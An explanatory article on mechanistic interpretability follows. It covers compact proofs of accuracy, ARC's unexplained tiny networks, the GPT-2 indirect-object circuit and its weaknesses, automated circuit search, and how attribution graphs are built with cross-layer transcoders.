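Even a copy of a network's weights would explain 100% of the variation, so that percentage does not show how much of the network someone has understood. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed a stricter test, using the explanation to prove that the network is accurate. The proof must assume that any part the explanation does not cover behaves as badly as possible. With a good explanation, a short calculation should be enough to guarantee high accuracy.

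They tried this on an even simpler task, finding the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their transformers had one attention head and no MLP layer. The head attends about 3.4 times as much to a number as to the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number. On average, the 151 trained networks were right 99.92% of the time.

Running a network on all 16.8 million possible inputs proves its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A second proof uses the separation into QK and OV circuits to show that checking certain inputs with at most three different numbers is enough. This reduces the work to about 34 million operations and still guarantees at least 95.3% accuracy. A third proof uses the whole explanation and takes about 2 million operations, but guarantees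 only 70.2% accuracy.

The shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees because each shortcut ignored some small part of what the network does. A more faithful explanation improves this trade-off. The shortest proofs treat the QK circuit as if attention depended only on the size of the number attended to. In networks where this was closer to true, proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy. The relationship was fairly loose, however, and all the networks were trained on one simple task.

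Proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn a family of tasks that includes modular addition and combining two rearrangements of a set of objects. Of the two available explanations of these networks, one led to proofs with useful guarantees for most of the trained networks, while the other had gaps and so could not be turned into a short proof.

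Yip and colleagues applied the same standard to their neurons. Working only from the weights, without trying every input, they proved that the area estimate was off by no more than 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% is informative, but these are far above the true error of 3% to 5%. They knew that errors from neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, but had no efficient way to prove it. A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is poor, or only that the mathematics needed to derive a tighter bound from it is missing.

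This problem gets worse as networks get deeper. Gross and colleagues could safely simplify the QK circuit as a whole, but when they simplified each of its matrices separately and assumed the worst about how the small errors combined, the guarantee became useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors stay small in practice. If that is right, proofs of this kind may be infeasible for large networks even when the explanation behind them is good. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) nonetheless treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations, since both accuracy and simplicity raise the grade.

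### Tiny networks that remain unexplained

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, in January 2026 as test cases for full explanation. The networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a small set of neurons after each.

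ARC counts something as an explanation if researchers can use it to estimate the network's accuracy by reasoning from the weights. The estimate should be at least as good as one from running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computation. ARC's definition of full understanding is stricter. It counts the bits of information about the weights that researchers had to check for the explanation, then adds the bits of surprise that remain about the network's accuracy. The total should be no more than the number of bits of selection that training used to find those weights.

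The network for lists of two numbers has 10 parameters and passes. Its output is linear within each of six input regions. In four regions the weights guarantee the right answer, and in the other two they balance to within about one part in 2,000. From this, ARC calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. The explanation used about 40 bits, which is plausibly what training needed to balance the weights so well.

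The number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list, so checking them one by one soon becomes impossible. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers, and believes it understands that network more or less fully.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters and 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is 95.3% accurate. Five of its neurons are easy to interpret. One tracks the largest number up to the previous step, and others track the largest number with one position left out. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections and do not match anything in the handmade network, and the approximations for the first five contain errors that ARC could not explain. ARC would consider an estimate that matched random sampling a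 major breakthrough.

Progress since then has been partial. In replies to the release, independent researchers described more of the neurons, including a group that tracks the largest number, the second-largest and how long ago the largest appeared. Another contributor found that the network is linear for any given set of active neurons at each step. These descriptions relied heavily on observing the network as it ran, and the replies did not provide the estimate ARC had asked for.

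ARC has since turned to an easier problem. With the platform AIcrowd, it launched a contest to predict neurons' average activity from a network's weights more accurately than sampling can. The contest uses networks with random weights because, ARC acknowledges, even tiny trained networks are difficult for such methods.

### Why modular addition was tractable

The network that adds modulo 113 has more than 500 times as many parameters as the one ARC failed to explain. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Nanda and colleagues did not have to meet ARC's standard, and nobody has shown that their explanation would. Still, size was clearly not the main difficulty for ARC.

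Researchers knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute, so they could recognise a trigonometric identity when they found one in the weights. They could also check any claim on all 12,769 inputs. The AlgZoo networks take lists of real numbers, so researchers cannot test every input and have to reason about the ones they did not test.

The exact structure of the task probably helped most. Adding 1 moves every number one step around a circle, and a Fourier transform is the natural way to describe such movements. In Fourier coordinates, a matrix with thousands of entries became a few waves. Weight decay also helped by removing most of what did not fit this pattern. Finding the second-largest number in a list is also a simple task, but no known change of coordinates makes the 432-parameter network that does it similarly simple.

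Even with these advantages, Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to explain one circuit in a network that does only one thing. A production model has none of these advantages. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released in October 2024 and is far weaker than the leading models of December 2026, ordinary addition shares its weights with everything else the model can do.

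## Why did hand-traced circuits stay narrow in larger models?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) extended circuit tracing from networks that only add numbers to a language model trained on ordinary web text. It traced how GPT-2 small performs one small grammatical task. GPT-2 small is the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, with about 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. By 2024 this circuit had become the most studied one in any language model, so its weaknesses are unusually well known.

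### Indirect object identification

GPT-2 small should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object of the last clause. Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification (IOI). They generated prompts by filling 15 similar templates with random first names, places and objects, using both orders of the two names. The model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of over 100,000 prompts. The average logit difference, the gap between the two names' logits, was 3.56.

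A simple algorithm solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues identified 26 attention heads that carry out these steps:

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy the first "John" to the position after it |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one |
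| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and write its position |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the end, attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
| Name mover | 3 | At the end, attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

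They found these heads by working backwards from the output with path patching. This method replaces what one head sends directly to a later part of the model with what it would have sent for a sentence with three unrelated names, while keeping the other heads' outputs fixed. If the logit difference drops, the connection matters.

This led first to the name movers, which on average put 59% of their attention on "Mary". To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. More than 95% of the time, that name was among the five tokens the head promoted most strongly, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

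The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") control where the name movers attend. They write two signals, one for the name to avoid and one for the position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated the two by patching in these heads' output from altered sentences. Reversing the position signal alone changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99. Reversing both changed it to −3.16, which put "John" ahead by almost as much as "Mary" had been.

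Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit for faithfulness, minimality and completeness. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the full model's. To test minimality, they removed heads from the circuit. Removing each head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, although for some heads this showed only after they had removed certain others.

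The circuit did worse on completeness. If it contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should leave both with about the same score. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues also searched for sets that would produce a large gap between the two scores. The largest gap they found was 3.09, almost as large as the model's original score.

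A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than the 26-head circuit did. A circuit can therefore match the model's output better while leaving out more of what the model does.

The account also covers only attention heads. Removing any single MLP layer after the first had little effect on performance, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. Wang and colleagues did not work out what these layers contribute, so the circuit is far from a full explanation of how the model gets from input to output.

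Knowing the circuit let Wang and colleagues predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, then repeating the right name as well should cause errors. They tested this by inserting a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John hands over the milk. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

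### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small. (Chinchilla dates from 2022 and is far weaker than the leading models of December 2026.)

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, which requires both knowing the answer and naming its letter. A seven-billion-parameter version chose the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the full model did so 68% of the time. They studied only how the full model gets from the right answer to its letter, and only in six subjects where it does well.

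Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. On multiple-choice questions, 32 of the heads and 13 of the MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct effect favouring the correct letter. Lieberum and colleagues copied the activity of these 45 components from a run on one question into a run on another. If the answer to the first question was C, the model mostly answered C to the second.

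The most interesting of these components are the "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. They rely on earlier heads that bring information from the text of that answer to the end of the prompt. Other heads in the group attend to all four letters about equally, or mostly to one letter regardless of the answer.

Lieberum and colleagues then studied how a correct letter head identifies the right letter. Each head compares queries and keys that are 128 numbers long, but it could choose between A, B, C and D just as well with only three. They guessed that these three numbers encode an item's place in a list, such as "second". If so, the heads should also work with other labels.

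Changing the punctuation between the answers made no significant difference. But with random letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the lost performance, so part of what they encode must be specific to A, B, C and D. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. Lieberum and colleagues summarised the heads in a few lines of pseudocode, but cautioned that the pseudocode leaves out details that probably matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

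The methods for locating important components worked in a much larger model, but the explanation of what those components compute held fully only for the usual labels. The study also left out how Chinchilla determines which answer is correct, which is probably what most people would want explained.

### One kind of prompt at a time

Researchers trace a circuit using a chosen set of prompts, and the circuit they find may not apply to others. For example, in the sentences that mention Mary twice, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second mention. The IOI account does not cover this behavior because none of the original templates mentions her twice.

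*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests how well IOI circuits built for one version of the sentence work on others. An automated method built each circuit from 5% of GPT-2's connections, and a score of 1 would match the full model. The circuit for sentences that begin "John and Mary" and then repeat "John" scored −0.25 on sentences that begin "Mary and John". But it scored only 0.12 on the sentences it was built for, and a circuit for sentences with three people scored −0.85 on its own. These results are better evidence that the method works poorly at that circuit size than that the model uses different mechanisms for different versions.

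There is also evidence that some parts of circuits carry over between prompt styles. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compares two styles of prompt for the same task and looks for heads that represent the task itself. On average, 73% of these heads were the same for both styles, and they produced the same output. The comparison covers only heads that were consistently active when the model answered correctly, so it does not show that whole circuits are shared.

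### Heads with several jobs

The IOI circuit contains induction heads, which normally help continue repeated text. In this circuit, the S-inhibition heads use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John", which someone who knew induction heads only from repeated text would not have expected.

*Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which the role of a head shared by two circuits can change with the task. The head may respond to different information, or its output may affect later parts of the model differently.

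*From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies attention heads that make a model reuse material from its prompt. Searches based on different relations between words returned different sets of heads, but the sets repeatedly contained a common core that also worked for other relations. A list of heads is therefore weak evidence about whether two tasks use the same mechanism.

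*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) points out that ablating a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once. Ablation therefore shows that the head matters, but not which of its functions does. This problem appears to get worse as models grow.

### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, much less than they expected, because other heads took over. They suspected the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that later layers compensate for a missing attention layer even in models trained without dropout.

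Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

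Much of this apparent repair may be a side effect of layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the remaining contributions are divided by less and affect the logits more. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

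Some neurons also partly cancel what earlier heads write. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both effects, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has replaced the head.

The term "backup" may be misleading. On more varied text, Rushing and Nanda saw some of the IOI backup heads move names without any ablation. They suggest that several heads can move names, and that the earliest one to do so usually signals to the others that the name has been moved.

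Later layers also undo part of earlier layers' work when no component has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that adjacent layers partly reverse each other's contributions in five of seven families of open models, including Llama 3 and Gemma. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction. They did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it cannot explain the IOI backup heads. But in many newer models, the next layer may remove part of what a layer writes.

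Self-repair makes it hard to measure how much a head contributes, because the head's direct effect can differ widely from the effect of removing it. Rushing and Nanda think this matters less for deciding which heads belong in a circuit. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if ablation understates their effect, though ablation could give the wrong answer for borderline heads.

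### Scores that depend on the test

The IOI circuit's 87% score depends on how Wang and colleagues removed the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used exactly the same procedure. It then retested the IOI circuit with different procedures.

Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues removed connections instead, the median score rose well above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. Scores fell when they removed activity at every token position, or when they replaced it with activity from another prompt instead of an average. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging also gave substantially higher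 scores than averaging the logit differences first.

The circuit also fails to match the model on many individual prompts, even though it matches on average. With the procedure fixed, the middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent.

Some of these choices change the task the circuit has to perform. Replacing a head's output with its average over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Setting the output to zero removes this shared information too, so the circuit must also include the parts that work out that a name comes next.

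Miller and colleagues showed the same thing in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program that calculates what proportion of the letters so far are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Setting this connection to zero breaks the program, but replacing its activity with its activity on another input changes nothing. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking positions counts as part of the task. Once Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuit with the same kind of ablation that the search used, three search methods recovered it perfectly.

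A circuit with a better faithfulness score can also do worse on new prompts. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports this for circuits of equal size that the same search method found from different samples of prompts. In one group of cases where this happened, choosing the better-scoring circuit lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

### Automating the search

Tracing circuits by hand takes a lot of work, as Lieberum and colleagues stressed after studying Chinchilla. The IOI circuit alone has 1,041 connections. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the slowest part of the process.

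A researcher still chooses the task, the prompts, a set of altered prompts and the units to study, such as heads and MLP layers. ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. It temporarily replaces the activity on each connection with activity from an altered prompt, and removes the connection for good if

D(G‖H without the connection) − D(G‖H) < τ

Here G is the full model, H is what remains of it so far, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much their predictions differ. The threshold τ is how much extra error the researcher accepts for each connection removed.

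Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC, their automated method for finding circuits, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's about 32,000 connections, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

ACDC was less reliable elsewhere. Its results depended heavily on the threshold, the altered prompts and the measure of success, and in one case on the order in which it tested the connections. It also tended to miss the negative name movers, which work against the right answer, because removing them can improve the score.

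ACDC tests connections one at a time, which is slow in a large model. Edge attribution patching instead estimates the effects of all connections together, using gradients, which show how the output would respond to small changes. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a refined version, EAP-IG, to models with three to four billion parameters and takes the smallest circuit it finds with a faithfulness of at least 85%. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) introduces CircuitLasso, which finds connections without relying on interventions. Whether CircuitLasso takes less compute than EAP-IG depends partly on how many parts of the model a researcher wants to include.

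Researchers also now have a common benchmark, *MIB* (2025), which scores search methods by how faithful their circuits are across a range of circuit sizes, so that a method isn't rewarded for one lucky choice of size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a competition based on MIB, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well. This suggests that any single search's output contains a good deal of noise.

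None of these searches shows what the components do. A program might return the same 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found without showing that some copy names and others mark a position to avoid. Wang and colleagues learned this from attention patterns, copying tests and specially designed altered sentences. Conmy and colleagues left this interpretation to researchers, and it was the step that gave Lieberum and colleagues the most trouble in Chinchilla.

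### Is the search too hard in principle?

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which can be combined into about 2 × 10⁴³ different sets. A researcher looking for the smallest set that reproduces a behaviour could not check them all one by one, though an algorithm might be able to find it without doing so.

*The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) analyses an early version of this problem for networks of simple threshold neurons. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied many versions of it for multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention. They proved that many are intractable, meaning that no algorithm can solve them in a reasonable time for every network unless standard assumptions such as P ≠ NP are false. Many remain intractable even when an approximate answer is enough, but some more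 modest questions about circuits are tractable.

These results concern the worst case. Mathematicians prove them by constructing networks in which finding the circuit would also solve another problem already known to be hard. The proofs do not show that training produces such networks. Fast methods often work well on typical cases of problems that are hard in the worst case, and ACDC found a sensible circuit for comparing years. The results still rule out a fast method that is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network.

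*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) develops search methods with proofs about the circuits they return. It also proves that removing parts one at a time, as ACDC does, can miss a minimal circuit. For example, the search can keep two parts that cancel each other out, because removing either one alone changes the output even though removing both does not.

### Cost and principle

Labour and computing time are practical obstacles, and automation has reduced the need for both. Self-repair adds work because researchers have to remove heads in groups as well as singly, but it need not hide a mechanism permanently. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing a group of heads together.

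More computing power would not remove the dependence on ablation, because researchers would still have to decide whether choosing to output a name at all is part of the IOI task. They can state exactly which question their circuit is meant to answer, but the explanation then covers only that question.

The choice of units also limits circuits in a way that a better search cannot fix. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for different tasks in Llama-3.2-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, and finds 17 components shared by all the circuits. Three are attention heads, one of which attends mostly to the start of the text, while the other two attend to whichever tokens matter for the task. The other 14 are whole MLP layers, whose role nobody has yet analysed.

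The overlap may be real, since a model could well use the same general-purpose components for many tasks. But two tasks that use different features within one MLP layer would also appear to overlap. A search that treats each layer as a single unit cannot distinguish these cases, so researchers need smaller units.

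## How is an attribution graph built?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model produced one token on one prompt. Most of its nodes are features learned by a separate network, and each feature is a much smaller unit than an MLP layer.

Ameisen and colleagues built these graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their first example is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG". The organisation is fictional, so the model has to work out the acronym.

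### Learning the features

Before choosing a prompt, researchers run the model on a large amount of text, record the inputs and outputs of every MLP layer, and train a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) to predict the outputs from the inputs. The CLT has a set of features for each layer. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what it responds to, and a separate decoder vector for its own layer and each later layer, which determines what the feature adds to that layer's predicted output.

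Write xₗ for the residual stream that enters the MLP at layer l. The activations of that layer's features are

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

where the rows of Eₗ are the encoder vectors. Each feature measures how strongly the stream points in its direction, and JumpReLU sets the result to zero if it is below a threshold. The CLT then reconstructs the MLP's output at layer l from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

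ŷₗ = D(1→l) a₁ + D(2→l) a₂ + … + D(l→l) aₗ

where D(k→l) contains the decoder vectors with which layer k's features write to layer l. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σₗ Σᵢ tanh(c × ‖dₗ,ᵢ‖ × aₗ,ᵢ)

Here yₗ is the true MLP output, and dₗ,ᵢ is all of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end. Tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, so the second loss roughly counts the active features instead of adding up their strengths. Multiplying each activation by the length of dₗ,ᵢ prevents the CLT from lowering the penalty just by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors. λ sets the trade-off between few active features and small errors, and c sets how quickly the penalty levels off.

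The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, of which an average of 88 are active per token. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token.

An active transcoder feature adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the MLP layer's output. A sparse autoencoder would be less useful here, because its features would still affect later ones through the layer's neurons, where each feature's effect depends on what else is active.

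Models often amplify the same information in layer after layer, so letting features write to later layers makes the graph shorter. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" had a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder (CLT) collapsed them into features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it can hide real steps. The per-layer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT graph does not.

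CLTs are also larger than per-layer transcoders. In a model with n layers, a CLT has about n/2 times as many decoder weights for the same number of features. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on one H100, a data-centre chip. Training a CLT with 5 million features for the nine-billion-parameter version would take about 3,800 hours.

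### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with the CLT in place of the MLP layers. Attention works as before, but the CLT now reads a residual stream altered by its own earlier errors, so the errors build up from layer to layer. On test prompts that excluded easy predictions, the best replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original only half the time.

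To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues correct these errors. They run the original model on the prompt and record each head's attention shares, the factors by which normalisation rescales the stream, and the true output of every MLP layer. The local replacement model uses the recorded shares and factors instead of computing its own. At every layer and token position, it also adds an error term

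rₗ = yₗ − ŷₗ

which makes up the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction. Its internal activity and its logits then match the original model's exactly.

This match is not evidence that the features explain anything. A CLT with random weights would match just as well, because the error terms would correct everything it got wrong. The features explain the output well only if most of the influence on it runs through them instead of through error terms.

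### Computing the edges

The graph's nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the CLT cannot account for them.

The weight of an edge from a source feature s to a target t is how much s contributes to the input of t:

edge(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) is its linear effect, the amount by which the target's input would rise if the source's activation rose by 1. To find the linear effect, researchers follow everything the source writes to the point where the target reads it:

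w(s→t) = Σₗ dₛ(l)ᵀ J(l→t) eₜ

The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. The vector dₛ(l) is what the source writes at layer l, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix J(l→t) maps a vector written at layer l to its effect on the target's input, adding up all the routes through the rest of the model. A step that stays at the same token position leaves the vector unchanged, and a step through an attention head multiplies it by the head's attention share and its OV matrix.

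J is constant only because the attention shares and normalisation factors are fixed. In the ordinary model, a stronger source feature could change where later heads attend, and could also change the factor that rescales the whole stream. Doubling the source's activation might then more than double its effect, or reverse it, and the result would depend on which other features were active. There would be no clear way to divide a target's activity among its sources. With attention and normalisation fixed, everything between two features is multiplication by constants and addition, so a target's total input is the sum of its incoming edges:

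hₜ = Σₛ edge(s→t)

If the target is a feature, its threshold then determines whether it is active. These thresholds are the only nonlinear steps left.

Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended to "Digital". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) addresses this gap. The edge weights also apply only to this prompt, because another prompt would have different attention shares and error terms.

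The calculation takes fairly little compute. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) explain in *circuit-tracer* that one backward pass, the procedure that training uses to compute gradients, gives the exact weights of all the edges into one target. An earlier method switched off each active feature in turn, which required a separate run of the model every time.

### Pruning by influence

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues score each node by its influence on the output along every path. They take the absolute value of each edge's weight and divide it by the total for all edges into the same target, so that each target's incoming weights add up to 1. These normalized weights form a matrix A.

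The strength of a path is the product of its edges. A² contains the total strength of all two-step paths between each pair of nodes, A³ does the same for three-step paths, and so on. The total influence is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The expression on the right gives the whole sum with a single matrix inversion.

A made-up example graph has four nodes: the token "Digital", an error node, a "say D" feature and the output "DAG". The token adds 5 to the feature's input and the error node subtracts 3, so the feature's activation is 2. Each unit of activation adds 4 to the logit of "DAG", so the edge from the feature to the output has a weight of 8. The token and the error node also each add 1 directly to the logit.

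If we ignore the signs, the feature gets 0.625 of its input from the token and 0.375 from the error node. The output gets 0.8 of its input from the feature and 0.1 each from the token and the error node.

| Source | Direct (A) | Through the feature (A²) | Influence on "DAG" (B) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Say D" feature | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 44% |
| "Digital" token | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5 | 0.6 | 33% |
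| Error node | 0.1 | 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 | 0.4 | 22% |

No path has more than two steps, so A³ and all later terms are zero. By default, pruning keeps the most influential nodes, up to 80% of the total influence. The feature and the token together account for 78%, so pruning removes the error node.

Direct edges alone would have ranked the token and the error node equally. But the influence score measures only how much a node matters, not whether it supported or opposed the output. With signs included, the token changes the logit by 1 + 5 × 4 = 21, while the error node changes it by 1 − 3 × 4 = −11.

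If the graph includes several possible output tokens, the method weights each by its probability. It then prunes the remaining edges in a similar way, keeping about 98% of their influence. Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand. Pruning typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges, while reducing the share of behaviour explained by about 20%. The size of a published graph depends partly on the thresholds its makers choose. For another acronym prompt, the default threshold left 55 nodes, and a threshold of 95% left 236. Other researchers use different settings, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) keeps 95% of the edge influence.

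### Grouping features into supernodes

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, many with almost the same role. In the acronym graph, three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. These differences don't matter for the acronym, because all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues therefore group them into one supernode. The researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it, the tokens it promotes and its neighbours in the graph.

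Grouping is necessary because learned features are often narrower than the roles researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say during" feature that was active on all of them.

Grouping features into supernodes also takes judgement. In a graph about the basketball player Michael Jordan, for example, one feature in the "Michael Jordan" supernode responds more strongly to the word "synergy". Ameisen and colleagues tried several ways of clustering features automatically, but none produced all the groups they needed. Language models can now do some of this work. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes a system that labels and groups features automatically, which its developers tried on 100 prompts about capital cities.

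After grouping, the acronym graph has three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word's features activate features for saying its first letter in the right place in the acronym. Those features promote a "say DAG" feature and the output. The word features also have direct edges to the output, which represent information that attention heads copy without passing it through any further MLP features. Features for being inside an acronym, or inside one that begins with N, also raise the logit of "DAG".

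"National" has very little influence in this graph. Its initial is already in the prompt, so the model doesn't need to produce it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word matters mainly because it affects where the heads attend, which the graph cannot show.

### Testing the graph

The graph describes the local replacement model, so its implications for the original model are hypotheses. Researchers test them by changing a supernode's features in the original model and checking whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

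CLT features write to many layers, so researchers have to choose a range of layers in which to apply a change to the features' activations. They calculate the MLP outputs that the new activations would produce in that range and hold the outputs at those values. The model then computes the later layers itself, with attention still fixed at its original pattern. Ameisen and colleagues call this constrained patching. Adding the change at every layer while the model runs could count part of it twice, since a change in layer 2 may already cause part of the change in layer 3.

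The acronym experiments set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its original value. Suppressing a word's features weakened the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a group labelled "say DA_". Suppressing the "say _A" group had only a minor effect on the output. That group contains one feature, compared with six in "say D_", and acts on the output indirectly, through "say DA_". Suppressing it at five times the strength did affect the output.

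Some of these results were almost certain in advance. Suppose a graph implies that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of some token. Suppressing A will almost always weaken B, because the experiment uses the same decoder and encoder vectors, and the same fixed attention, as the edge from A to B. The experiment is informative because it also shows whether C and the logit change.

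In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence. They also chose their labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

Other choices make the tests more lenient. For each acronym supernode, Ameisen and colleagues used the range of layers that reduced the logit most. Setting features to zero was often not enough to change the model's prediction, so they had to push the features to negative values. They think this was necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. Their predictions of the effects were also much less accurate many layers after the change.

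### One prompt instead of one task

To trace how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, Wang and colleagues had to choose the task first and compare many sentences with altered versions. Building an attribution graph requires only one prompt and an output token to explain. The graph's features exist before anyone chooses the prompt, so it can reveal steps that nobody thought to look for. It also includes what MLP layers compute, which the GPT-2 circuit left out.

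The GPT-2 circuit showed how some heads control where others attend. In an attribution graph, heads appear only as part of the edges, not as nodes.

Building a graph from a single prompt also limits what the graph can establish. In a joint post, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several other organisations compare attribution graphs to execution traces, which record what a program did on one input. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but it does not directly show how the model does addition in general.

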